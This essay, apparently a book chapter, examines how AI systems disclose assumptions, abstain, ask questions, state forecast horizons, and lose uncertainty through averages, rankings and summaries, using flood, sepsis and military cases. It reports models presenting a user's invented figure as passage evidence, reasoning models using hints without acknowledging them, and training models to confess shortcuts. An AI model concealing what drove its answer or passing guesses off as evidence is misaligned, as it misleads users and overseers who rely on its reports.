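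A made-up fact in a question can also hide that information is missing. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that gave no price for the 14 things a man called Jones had to sell. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. That reply is defensible because "given that" invites a conditional answer. Some models' answers to questions about a written passage are harder to defend. They introduced an invented figure from the question with the words "The passage states", which makes a user's guess look like evidence from the passage.

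Models also leave out assumptions that a specialist would expect to see. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined how language models set up risk prediction in healthcare, employment and child welfare. One prompt included an instruction to train the predictor only on untreated cases. This excludes outcomes that treatment has changed, but it requires two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded details, those who were treated must have been at no more risk than those who weren't, and some people of every kind must have gone untreated.

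In a first set of models, only 13 of 534 otherwise suitable responses named even one such assumption. In a later set of frontier models, 95 of 450 did. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for much of the improvement in child welfare, where it named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, compared with 25 of 120 for the other frontier models. The omission is therefore avoidable, although naming one assumption is a weak standard because the method needs both.

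### What the 70% depends on

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the dam operator will cut the release during the morning. The chance of passing the danger mark is 70% if the release stays unchanged and 20% if the operator cuts it. The overall chance is

> 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.55

The original record gave the 70% in one field and "The dam's release stays unchanged" in another. Both entries are correct, but an officer who uses the 70% without accounting for a possible change in the release is acting on a figure 15 points too high. (The chance that the release stays unchanged is also 70%, by coincidence.)

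Suppose she must also decide whether to empty a riverside warehouse. Moving the stock costs £6,000 and a flood would ruin £10,000 worth, so moving it pays if the chance of a flood is above 60%. She would move it at 70%, but at 55% leaving it costs £5,500 on average, £500 less than moving it.

To get from 70% to 55%, she needs to know how likely the assumption is to fail and what the forecast becomes if it does. If a cut had only a 5% chance, the overall figure would be 67.5%. If a cut were as likely as before but lowered the forecast only to 65%, the overall figure would be 68.5%. In either case she could ignore the dam. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a false assumption would affect a judgment, but that explanation is of limited use without the probability that the assumption is false. A fuller entry would be:

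> I assume the dam's release will stay unchanged, which is 70% likely. If the operator cuts it, the chance of passing the mark falls to 20%. The overall chance is 55%.

Somebody has to estimate the 30%, and the estimate may be little more than a guess. The record can label it "low analytic confidence". Leaving the estimate out would be worse, because the officer would then treat the assumption as certain.

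The overall figure also makes it easier to hold the supplier to account. The town can score the 55% forecast whatever the operator does, but it can score the 70% forecast only on days when the release stayed the same. A supplier that attached enough conditions to its forecasts could explain away every miss. Long lists of conditions are also less likely to be met in full. If a forecast depends on five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold, all five will hold only 59% of the time.

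### Asking, answering conditionally and abstaining

When a necessary fact is missing, the system can ask for it, answer conditionally ("70% if the release is unchanged, 20% if the operator cuts it"), or abstain, which means declining to answer or recommend because there isn't enough information. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on reasoning problems with a premise removed, and distinguishes silently inventing the missing fact from openly assuming it. The training favours questions and conditional answers over a generic refusal, which seems right because the first two show the user what to find out.

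An AI can also combine the responses. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle everyday tasks, has a category for agents that give a provisional answer and ask for the missing fact at the same time. That would suit a duty officer at 06:00, who could act on the conditional forecast while a colleague phoned the dam.

Abstaining can also do harm. If the flood system gives no advice, the road stays open, which is dangerous if the river rises. Abstaining is safer when the default is harmless, or when the system has no usable forecast for any of the possibilities.

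Asking takes time, so the system needs a rule for deciding when it is worthwhile:

Asking for missing information is worthwhile if choosing with the answer, rather than without it, would reduce the expected loss by more than waiting would add.

For the warehouse, the best choice now is to leave the stock, at an expected cost of £5,500. If the officer first finds out what the operator will do, there is a 70% chance that she will hear "unchanged" and move the stock for £6,000, and a 30% chance that she will hear "cut" and leave it, at an expected cost of £2,000. Her expected cost is then 0.7 × 6,000 + 0.3 × 2,000 = £4,800. Finding out therefore saves her £700 on average, so she should wait for the answer if waiting costs less than that.

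The same answer has no value in deciding whether to close the road. A flood on the open road would cost ten times as much as closing it, so she would close it whether the chance of flooding was 70% or 20%. A system that asks whenever it is uncertain would waste her time here, because no reply could change her decision. The phone call is worth the full £700 only if the operator's answer is reliable. It is worth less if he says "probably unchanged" or hasn't decided yet.

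### Tests of whether models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on their benchmark AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises or no known answer, and others lacked a detail needed to answer them. The researchers made some of the incomplete questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information, even if it also gave a partial answer.

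Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave definite answers. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The researchers used a small language model to classify the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

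Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often a model's reasoning mentioned missing information and how often the model abstained in its final answer. They compared two open models as released, the same models prompted to check for missing information first, and versions trained with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. A model trained this way has to state whether the question is answerable and stop if it isn't.

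| Model and version | Reasoning mentions the gap | Final answer abstains | Complete questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, as released | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompted | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, trained | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, as released | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompted | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

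As released, both models usually answered even after their reasoning had identified the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch: reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain. Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated the mismatch in Gu and colleagues' test, partly because its format requires the model to stop after an "unanswerable" verdict. For Qwen3, a prompt alone produced most of the improvement. The trained version still missed the gap in about 27% of incomplete questions, and the stopping rule can't help when the model doesn't notice the gap.

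The reward in this training also reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Abstaining earns one point on an incomplete question and loses one on a complete question. A correct answer to a complete question earns one point, and any other answer earns nothing. If a model has a 90% chance of solving the question when it is complete, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance that information is missing is above about 66%. A hospital might well want its system to abstain at a much lower probability.

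Newer commercial models differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both versions let the model abstain. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

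Wilcox and colleagues call it "false abstention" when a model abstains although the right answer is available. The term is a little harsh, because the models hadn't seen the papers, and a model that can't tell which option is right has good reason to abstain whether or not the right one is listed. Astra abstained on 63% of the questions with a right answer and 74% of those without one, so frequent abstention isn't proof that a model is sensitive to what is missing. The test is only indirect evidence about incomplete requests, though, because it removes an answer option rather than a fact.

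### Tests of whether models ask the right question

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed one necessary fact from each problem and had models choose, from a list, a question whose answer would make the problem solvable. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, a model needs to ask how many she started with. The best models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly on more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but none reached 50% on logic puzzles or on planning problems about stacking blocks.

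The logic scores barely changed when the researchers counted only puzzles that a model could solve when given the missing fact, so finding that fact was a separate difficulty from solving the puzzle. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep chose the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles, which shows that the task was possible.

In a real conversation, a model has to decide what to ask without a list of questions to choose from. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations described in *Medmarks* (2026), includes "context-seeking" as one of its seven themes. This theme assesses whether a model recognizes that key information is missing and seeks the most informative part of it.

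*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on a related task, interviewing simulated patients. The models asked about only 40% to 62% of what the benchmark required. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that patients expressed but 41 for covering the necessary questions, so a model can satisfy a patient without finding out what is wrong.

Every model covered more of the necessary questions with a well-informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried novice who had the same illness. The average difference was 7 points, and the models also obtained 16 points more of the forthcoming patient's medical facts. Language models played the patients, and a language model did the grading, so the differences may be larger or smaller in a clinic. The pattern is still worrying, because the people least likely to volunteer a crucial fact most need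 the system to ask for it.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from software tasks and let agents ask a user questions. GPT-5.2's success rate rose 22 points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18% of its attempts but gained the most per question.

*HiL-Bench* (2026), from Scale AI, scores agents on the share of their questions that concern a real obstacle and the share of obstacles they ask about. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. Suppose a task has five obstacles. An agent that asks ten questions, four of which each concern a different obstacle, has shares of 40% and 80% and scores 0.53. An agent that needs 40 questions to ask about all five obstacles scores only 0.22.

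### Whether the list matches what the system relied on

A list of assumptions is useful only if it includes what the recommendation actually depended on and if doubt about an item leads to some action. A language model can write a plausible list for almost any recommendation by using generic items such as "Assumes that the data are accurate," which applies to every forecast.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turned written briefs into engineering designs and tagged some details as assumed, but the tags had too little effect. When the agent was free to ask about anything, its questions corrected all six remaining misreadings in one group of tasks, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting its questions to the details it had tagged as assumed stopped the needless ones but lost three correct results,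 because the agent didn't ask about those details. The paper suggests that software could track unanswered assumptions itself, or require someone to resolve them, rather than relying on the agent to ask.

Omitted assumptions are hard to detect. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and checked whether reasoning models acknowledged using them. The models sometimes used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A list of assumptions compiled from that reasoning would have left out the hint, even though it decided the answer.

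OpenAI described a possible remedy in December 2025. It trained models to report their own shortfalls in a separate statement after the answer, and rewarded the statement only for honesty, so that models would not be penalized for admitting a shortcut. This could reduce concealment, but it can't reveal an assumption the model can't report. The training also works only if someone can judge whether the statement is honest.

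Testers can check a listed assumption more directly, without relying on the model's own account, by changing it and running the system again to see whether the advice changes. For the river, they would enter the same morning's data with the dam's release unchanged, then cut, then increased. If the forecast is 70% each time, it doesn't depend on the release, and the record is wrong to list the release as an assumption. They would then change things that are not on the list. If the forecast falls to 50% when they change the day from Tuesday to Sunday, the system relies on the day of the week and hasn't disclosed it.

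Comparing the probabilities works better than comparing the recommendations. The flood system would recommend closing the road at both 70% and 20%, so a tester who looked only at the recommendation would wrongly conclude that the dam didn't matter. Changing one input at a time can also miss a dependence. If either the gauge or the radar alone can support the forecast, removing one will change nothing, even though the system needs at least one of them.

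Testing a language model requires repeated runs because the same input can produce different answers. Suppose an assistant advises emptying the warehouse in 14 of 20 runs with the release unchanged, and in 9 of 20 with a cut. If the cut made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. With the same proportions in 200 runs each, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

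The test also produces the forecast to record beside the assumption. If entering a cut in the dam's release lowers the forecast to 20%, the officer can see what the system would predict after the operator calls to report one. The town can check whether 20% is correct only by looking at days when the operator did cut the release.

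## Stating how far ahead a prediction holds

The assumption about the dam can be right at 06:00 and wrong by noon, so the officer also needs to know how long she can rely on the advice. The river record gives a prediction horizon (the period ahead that a prediction covers) of 12 hours, but not when those hours start or whether the advice will still be usable at 11:00.

### Four times behind one timestamp

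A message stamped "06:00" could be referring to any of four times:

| Time | Meaning | On the river road |
|---|---|---|
| Data time | The moment up to which the data are current | 06:00 for the road gauge and radar, 03:00 for the upstream gauge |
| Time of issue | When the system sent the advice | 06:00 |
| Period predicted | When the predicted event would happen | 18:00 |
| Expiry | When the user should stop relying on the advice | 09:00, when the next forecast is due, or as soon as the dam's release changes |

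Software often mixes up the time a forecast was made and the time it was last loaded. A screen that reads "updated 10:00" may only have reloaded the forecast from 06:00. The wording also needs to make clear whether a forecast covers a whole period or a single time, because a river could pass the danger mark at 15:00 and drop below it again by 18:00. The chance that the river is above the mark at some point during the day is therefore at least as high as the chance that it is above the mark at 18:00.

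Even when experts label a forecast's start time, the forecast can use data from after that time. According to a slide from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, its system uses observations from up to three hours after the labelled start. Comparing such a forecast with one whose data stopped at the labelled start would give the ECMWF forecast up to three hours of extra data.

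A language model's training text also ends at a certain date, called the training cutoff, which users rarely see. Suppose a model's cutoff is in January and the council raises the river road by 30 cm in March. If the officer asks in October what river level floods the road, the model may give the old figure in an answer dated October. Retrieving current documents helps only if they contain the relevant facts. If they give the river's level but not the road's new height, the model will probably use the height from its training.

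A language model has usually seen less about the last few months before its training cutoff than about earlier periods, because people go on writing about an event for years. Its disclosure record should give the cutoff as well as the dates of the documents the model retrieved.

### How error grows with the horizon

Suppose the flood system's forecasts for one hour ahead have errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and every further hour adds an independent error of the same size. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the standard deviation after h hours is

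> 10 cm × √h

At 12 hours this is about 35 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of the river being above the 4.0 m danger mark depends on both the forecast level and the horizon:

| Hours ahead | Standard deviation of error | Chance if the forecast is 4.18 m | Chance if the forecast is 3.82 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 96% | 4% |
| 3 | 17 cm | 85% | 15% |
| 12 | 35 cm | 70% | 30% |
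| 24 | 49 cm | 64% | 36% |

A longer horizon makes a forecast above the mark less alarming and a forecast below it more alarming. Closing the road is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. The officer should therefore leave the road open if a forecast of 3.82 m is for an hour ahead. If it is for 12 hours ahead, she should plan to close the road unless she can wait for a later forecast. A chart can show this as a band that widens with time, but *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses and shift planners often misread such bands on a 30-day forecast.

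The square-root rule holds only if each hour's error is independent. If the model underestimates the runoff from every hour of rain, the errors add up directly and could reach 120 cm after 12 hours. The rule also fails at long horizons. As the error grows, the predicted chance of passing the mark approaches 50%, which is far too high for a river that passes it on three days a year. Beyond some horizon, the best forecast is the base rate. The town should therefore measure the errors at each horizon instead of extrapolating from the first hour.

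Assumptions also become less reliable with time. Suppose the forecast assumes that the pumps at the mill keep running, and there is a 98% chance each hour that they will. The chance that they run for a whole day is 0.98 to the power of 24, or 62%, and the chance that they run for a week is 3%.

This calculation can help to set the expiry time. If the town wants at least a 90% chance that the pumps are still running, the advice should expire after five hours, when the chance is 0.98⁵ = 90.4%. If a phone call confirms that they are running, the five hours start again. The calculation assumes a constant risk, so it wouldn't work for a dam release that an operator reviews at 10:00 every morning. In that case the advice should expire at 10:00.

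### Skill by lead time

Weather services measure how good their forecasts are at each lead time, the interval between a forecast and the moment it describes. They usually report skill, the percentage by which a forecast scores better than a simple alternative such as the base rate.

Suppose always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.20. If the flood system scores 0.05 at one hour, 0.14 at 12 hours and 0.20 at three days, its skill is 75%, 30% and zero. The system should not issue its own three-day forecasts, because they score no better than the base rate.

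ECMWF (2025) put an AI system, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside its physics-based one. It is an ensemble, which means it produces many forecasts (51 in this case) with slight variations. If 36 of the 51 predict heavy rain on Thursday, the raw probability of heavy rain is 71%. The forecasts begin close together and drift apart over their 15 days, so the ensemble estimates how uncertainty grows in the present weather. The square-root rule gives the same growth whether the weather is settled or stormy.

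ECMWF scores its ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as more than 1 mm or 2 mm of rain. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* compares its AI ensemble with its physics-based one over about a year of forecasts. Measured against weather station observations, the AI ensemble predicted temperature near the ground better at every lead time. It predicted rainfall better only in the first half of the forecast period, and the physics-based ensemble was better for wind. The largest improvement ECMWF reports is 25%, but an overall claim of "up to 25% better" would be little use to someone who needs to know about rain in 12 days' time.

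The comparison also depended on what data ECMWF used to check the forecasts. At short lead times, the AI ensemble could look worse when ECMWF checked it against the physics-based system's own estimate of the weather, but not when ECMWF checked it against readings from weather stations and balloons.

Disclosing uncertainty by lead time works well in weather forecasting because feedback is frequent and fast. ECMWF issues new forecasts every day and can score each one at every lead time within 15 days. Few other users of AI get nearly as many results.

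Tests of language models as forecasters should also report results by horizon, but they have two extra difficulties. The model may remember the outcome of an event that happened before its training cutoff, or a search tool can find the outcome on a page edited after the event. Short-term questions also produce results sooner, so if a test has 100 questions due in a week and 100 due in a year, its score after two months covers only the one-week questions. The forecasts about open conjectures discussed earlier all had the same deadline, so they couldn't show how the model's accuracy changes with the horizon.

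### Grand Forks, 1997

On 27 February 1997 the US National Weather Service issued an outlook for the spring flood on the Red River at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river from Grand Forks, North Dakota. The agency expected a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49.0 feet if normal amounts fell. The record crest, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

The outlook included no margin of error. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, part of its review of the disaster, the model used on the Red River couldn't produce an objective estimate of uncertainty. The forecasters ran it assuming no further precipitation and assuming normal precipitation, but never assuming more than normal.

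The forecasters repeated the figure of 49 feet until 13 April. On 5 and 6 April, a blizzard dropped the equivalent of one to three inches of rain. Because precipitation was now above normal, the forecasters removed the words "with normal precipitation" from the outlook but kept the number. For the next week, each bulletin had a new time of issue but a crest figure from before the blizzard. The storm had disrupted data collection, and estimates from a new aerial snow survey didn't reach the forecasters until 13 April.

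The next day they forecast a crest of 50 feet, and by the evening of 18 April they had raised the forecast in steps to 54 feet. The cities had built up their dikes for a possible crest of 52 feet, according to the National Academies, and the river broke through them on the 18th. It crested at 54.35 feet, more than five feet above the outlook.

The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, found that the river had reached or exceeded the higher outlook figure in 6 of the 12 years with outlooks between 1980 and 1997. Without 1997, the count is 5 of 11, so an outlook of 49 feet meant roughly an even chance that the river would go higher. Many users instead took 47.5 and 49 feet as the minimum and maximum. Repeating the number made it seem more certain, and some people found 49 feet reassuring because the city had survived a flood only 0.2 feet lower.

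A margin of error might not have saved the city. Much of the error came from converting the river's flow into a level at heights where nobody had measured how the two were related. The riverbed's very gentle slope accounted for about two feet of the difference, and the bridges for another 0.8 feet. A margin based on earlier, smaller floods might have been too narrow. But just telling the cities that past outlooks had been too low about half the time would have given them a reason to plan for more than 49 feet.

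Waiting until April to issue a forecast would have been worse, because the US Army Corps of Engineers used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early flood defences. A forecast can therefore be valuable many weeks ahead if people know how uncertain it is. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a later study of the disaster, blames both the forecasters, who communicated the uncertainty poorly, and the decision-makers, who misunderstood it. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that the Weather Service now stresses uncertainty more and uses the flood as a case study in how to communicate it.

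### Sepsis warnings after treatment has begun

A hospital warning needs to arrive before staff recognise the problem themselves. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, is a good test case because every hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death. Epic, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

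Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They recalculated the results using only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
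|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so staff learned almost nothing from a flag raised before treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion.

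The drop below 0.5 may partly reflect the scoring method. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores by chance. Counting only the scores before the first sign of treatment gives many sepsis patients fewer chances of a high score than patients who never needed treatment. When Do and colleagues tested a different model on patients in Berlin, the AUROC was 0.67 when they evaluated every hourly prediction of sepsis within six hours, and 0.61 when they evaluated one prediction per patient, six hours before onset.

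Epic's second version, from 2022, does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Counting only the time before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. When the model was right, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at one system to 7.1 hours at another. But the study left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, and there is the least time to give a warning for them.

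In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at a Massachusetts hospital group. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on. Excluding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics didn't lower the AUROC, but this could hardly have changed much, because sepsis begins with a culture or antibiotics under that definition. A stricter exclusion, of predictions made after the first lactate test, lowered the AUROC to 0.75. The new model is still far better than the old one, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were using in August 2025.

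Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions over different horizons. The ranges cover the four health systems:

| Sepsis occurs within | AUROC | Predictions above the alert threshold that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% |
| 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% |
| The rest of the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% |

Over longer horizons, the model is slightly worse at separating patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't, but more of its alerts are correct because there is more time for sepsis to develop. A supplier could therefore report the short-horizon figure for how well the model separates patients and the long-horizon figure for how many alerts are correct. A nurse who reads "high risk of sepsis" needs to know whether the risk applies to this afternoon or to any time before the patient goes home.

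Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, should define the outcome, its time horizon, and how and when they assessed it. They should also give the dates of their data. Both 2026 studies of Epic's model followed the checklist, but Wong and colleagues chose horizons of 4 and 12 hours while Dutta and colleagues chose 8 and 24, so their results are hard to compare. The checklist applies to research papers, so a hospital can follow it in a published study without displaying the horizon on the ward. Some tools do display it. The QRISK3 calculator shows patients how many people like them are likely to have a heart attack or stroke "within the next 10 years", according to Gray, Page and colleagues in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

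### When conditions drift

A range from conformal prediction, such as the "3.62 m to 4.74 m" calculated earlier, also depends on the forecast horizon. The method assumes that the new forecast's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past errors, and this assumption fails if the past errors come from a different horizon. If errors grow as in the river example, a 90% range based on one-hour errors would extend 16 cm either side of the forecast. For a 12-hour forecast, a range that wide would contain the true level only about 37% of the time. The town needs a separate set of past errors for each horizon.

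The assumption also fails when conditions change. If building work upstream made every forecast error 50% larger, the town's 90% ranges would contain the true level only 73% of the time. The software would still print "90%" because it bases the ranges on errors from before the work.

One response is to use only recent errors, such as those from the last 99 forecasts. This gradually removes errors from before the river changed, but it also discards rare events, and a window that contains no storms will produce ranges that are too narrow for the next storm.

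Adaptive conformal methods adjust the range after each result. A common version keeps a working miss rate, a, which starts at the target of 10%. After each forecast it makes this change:

> new a = old a + g × (10% − miss)

Here "miss" is 100% if the true level fell outside the range and 0% if it fell inside, and g sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With g at 0.02, a hit raises the working rate by 0.2 points, which narrows the next range slightly, while a miss lowers it by 1.8 points, which widens the range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate settles when one forecast in ten misses.

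If three storms in a row fall outside the range, the working rate drops from 10% to 4.6%, and the software uses the 96th smallest of the 99 past errors instead of the 90th. After six misses in a row, the rate is below zero and the range becomes infinitely wide. The officer can't use such a range to decide about a road, but can learn from it that the past errors are no longer a guide.

This method has a guarantee that doesn't require conditions to stay the same. Each change equals g times the gap between the target and the result, so the total change over T forecasts equals g × T times the gap between the target and the average miss rate. The working rate can't move far outside 0% to 100%, because an infinite range never misses and an empty one always does. In this example the total change is at most 0.92, so the average miss rate must be within

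> 0.92 ÷ (0.02 × T)

of the target. After 1,000 forecasts that is 4.6 percentage points. After 100 it is 46 points, which guarantees almost nothing. A larger g tightens the limit but makes the ranges jump about more.

The guarantee covers only the average over time. A system that gave an infinite range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would meet it. The method also adjusts only after a range has missed the outcome, so the first floods after the building work would still surprise the town.

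Feedback also arrives later when the horizon is longer. A system that issues a 12-hour river forecast every hour has sent out a dozen before it can score the first. With a ten-year risk of heart disease, patients receive scores for ten years before an adaptive method can make its first correction. Adaptive methods therefore suit river forecasts much better than long-term medical predictions. Even for river forecasts, an engineer who knows that building work starts on Monday can set every forecast based on the old errors to expire on Sunday night, without waiting for the forecasts to go wrong.

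## How uncertainty is lost between the model and the decision

An expiry time is useful only if the person making the decision sees it. In the river town, the same officer reads the record and closes the road. In a larger organisation, the forecast passes through several programs and people before it reaches the person deciding, and each can remove part of it.

Suppose a county now runs the flood system for 50 roads and uses two flood models instead of one. This is how one morning's forecast for the river road might travel:

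| Step | What the next person sees | What she can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 95% and 45% chance of passing the mark by 18:00 | |
| Merged display | 70% | The models disagree |
| Ranked list | River road, third of 50 | The 70%, and how narrowly the road came third |
| Threshold | "Close" | Whether the road came third or thirtieth |
| Summary | "The river road will flood this evening" | The silent gauge and the assumption about the dam |
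| Official notice | The same sentence under the county crest | A program wrote it |

Engineers chose the average, the ranking and the threshold, so the information those steps remove is lost by design. The dam may have been left out of the summary by accident, or a press officer may have cut it to make the closure sound beyond dispute. The finished sentence is the same either way, so readers would need the drafts to find out which happened.

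### Averages, rankings and thresholds

Averaging two models is often more accurate than picking one, but showing only the average hides their disagreement. With the same spread of errors as before, chances of 45% and 95% correspond to forecast levels of 3.96 m and 4.56 m. Their average is 4.26 m, which neither model forecasts. A barrier built to 4.4 m would probably be unnecessary if the first model is right and too low if the second is. An engineer who could see both figures would try to find out why the models disagree before ordering sandbags.

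A ranked list doesn't show how much the risks differ. Suppose the county has three pumps, so the fourth road on the list gets none. The third road's estimated chance of flooding is 70% and the fourth's is 69%, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The fourth road is then actually at greater risk about 44% of the time, so the ranking is only slightly better than chance at deciding which of the two should get the last pump. If the fourth road's estimate were 50%, the order would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but the list would look the same. The list also doesn't show whether any road is likely to flood, because it ranks them even on a dry day.

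A threshold suits the person whose costs the designers used to set it. The town closes the road at any probability above 10%, but the warehouse owner should move his stock only above 60%. Suppose the system advises "close" on 100 days, having estimated the probability at 15% on 60 of them, 40% on 30 and 90% on ten. The average is 30%, so an owner who sees only "close" should never move the stock. On the ten worst days, leaving it costs him £9,000 on average, compared with £6,000 for moving it. Not seeing the probabilities therefore costs him £30,000 over the 100 days, although the town's decisions are no worse.

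### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that an Israeli military system called Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. He reported that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said this number kept changing because it depended on the threshold score the army set.

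According to the same officers, the army checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists. Some spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. A list of names doesn't show who scored just above the threshold, and 20 seconds is too short to find out.

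The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could fit the same software if officers treated its output as a list of targets, which would have violated the army's stated procedure. The published evidence doesn't establish what officers did.

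### What summaries leave out

A threshold removes the same information every time, so people can learn what is missing, but what a summary omits is harder to predict. For example, a hypothetical trial might find that a drug eased back pain in 120 people over 60 for eight weeks. "The drug eases back pain" seems like a fair summary, but it also covers younger people and long-term use, which the trial did not test.

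*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

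These models are now well out of date, and the three named are among those that overgeneralised, so the range is not an average for all ten. A rate for scientific papers also does not apply directly to flood bulletins or intelligence. The failure of the accuracy prompt is the more useful result, because most organisations would try asking for accuracy first. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models for overgeneralisation and lowering the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random.

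Organisations also summarise summaries. If each summary independently has a 26% chance of broadening the claim, the chance that at least one of three successive summaries does so is about 60%. If each has a 73% chance, the figure is 98%. Errors that narrow the claim won't reliably cancel these out, because someone who works only from the second summary can't restore a limit that the first one dropped.

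People also leave out uncertainty when they pass on a forecast. A human assistant who reads that there is a 70% chance of flooding may write "will flood" because she thinks the number isn't important. But if someone asks her that afternoon, she can usually remember that the forecast gave a probability.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The other outlets were relaying CNN's story, so they don't corroborate it.

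Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account of what happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

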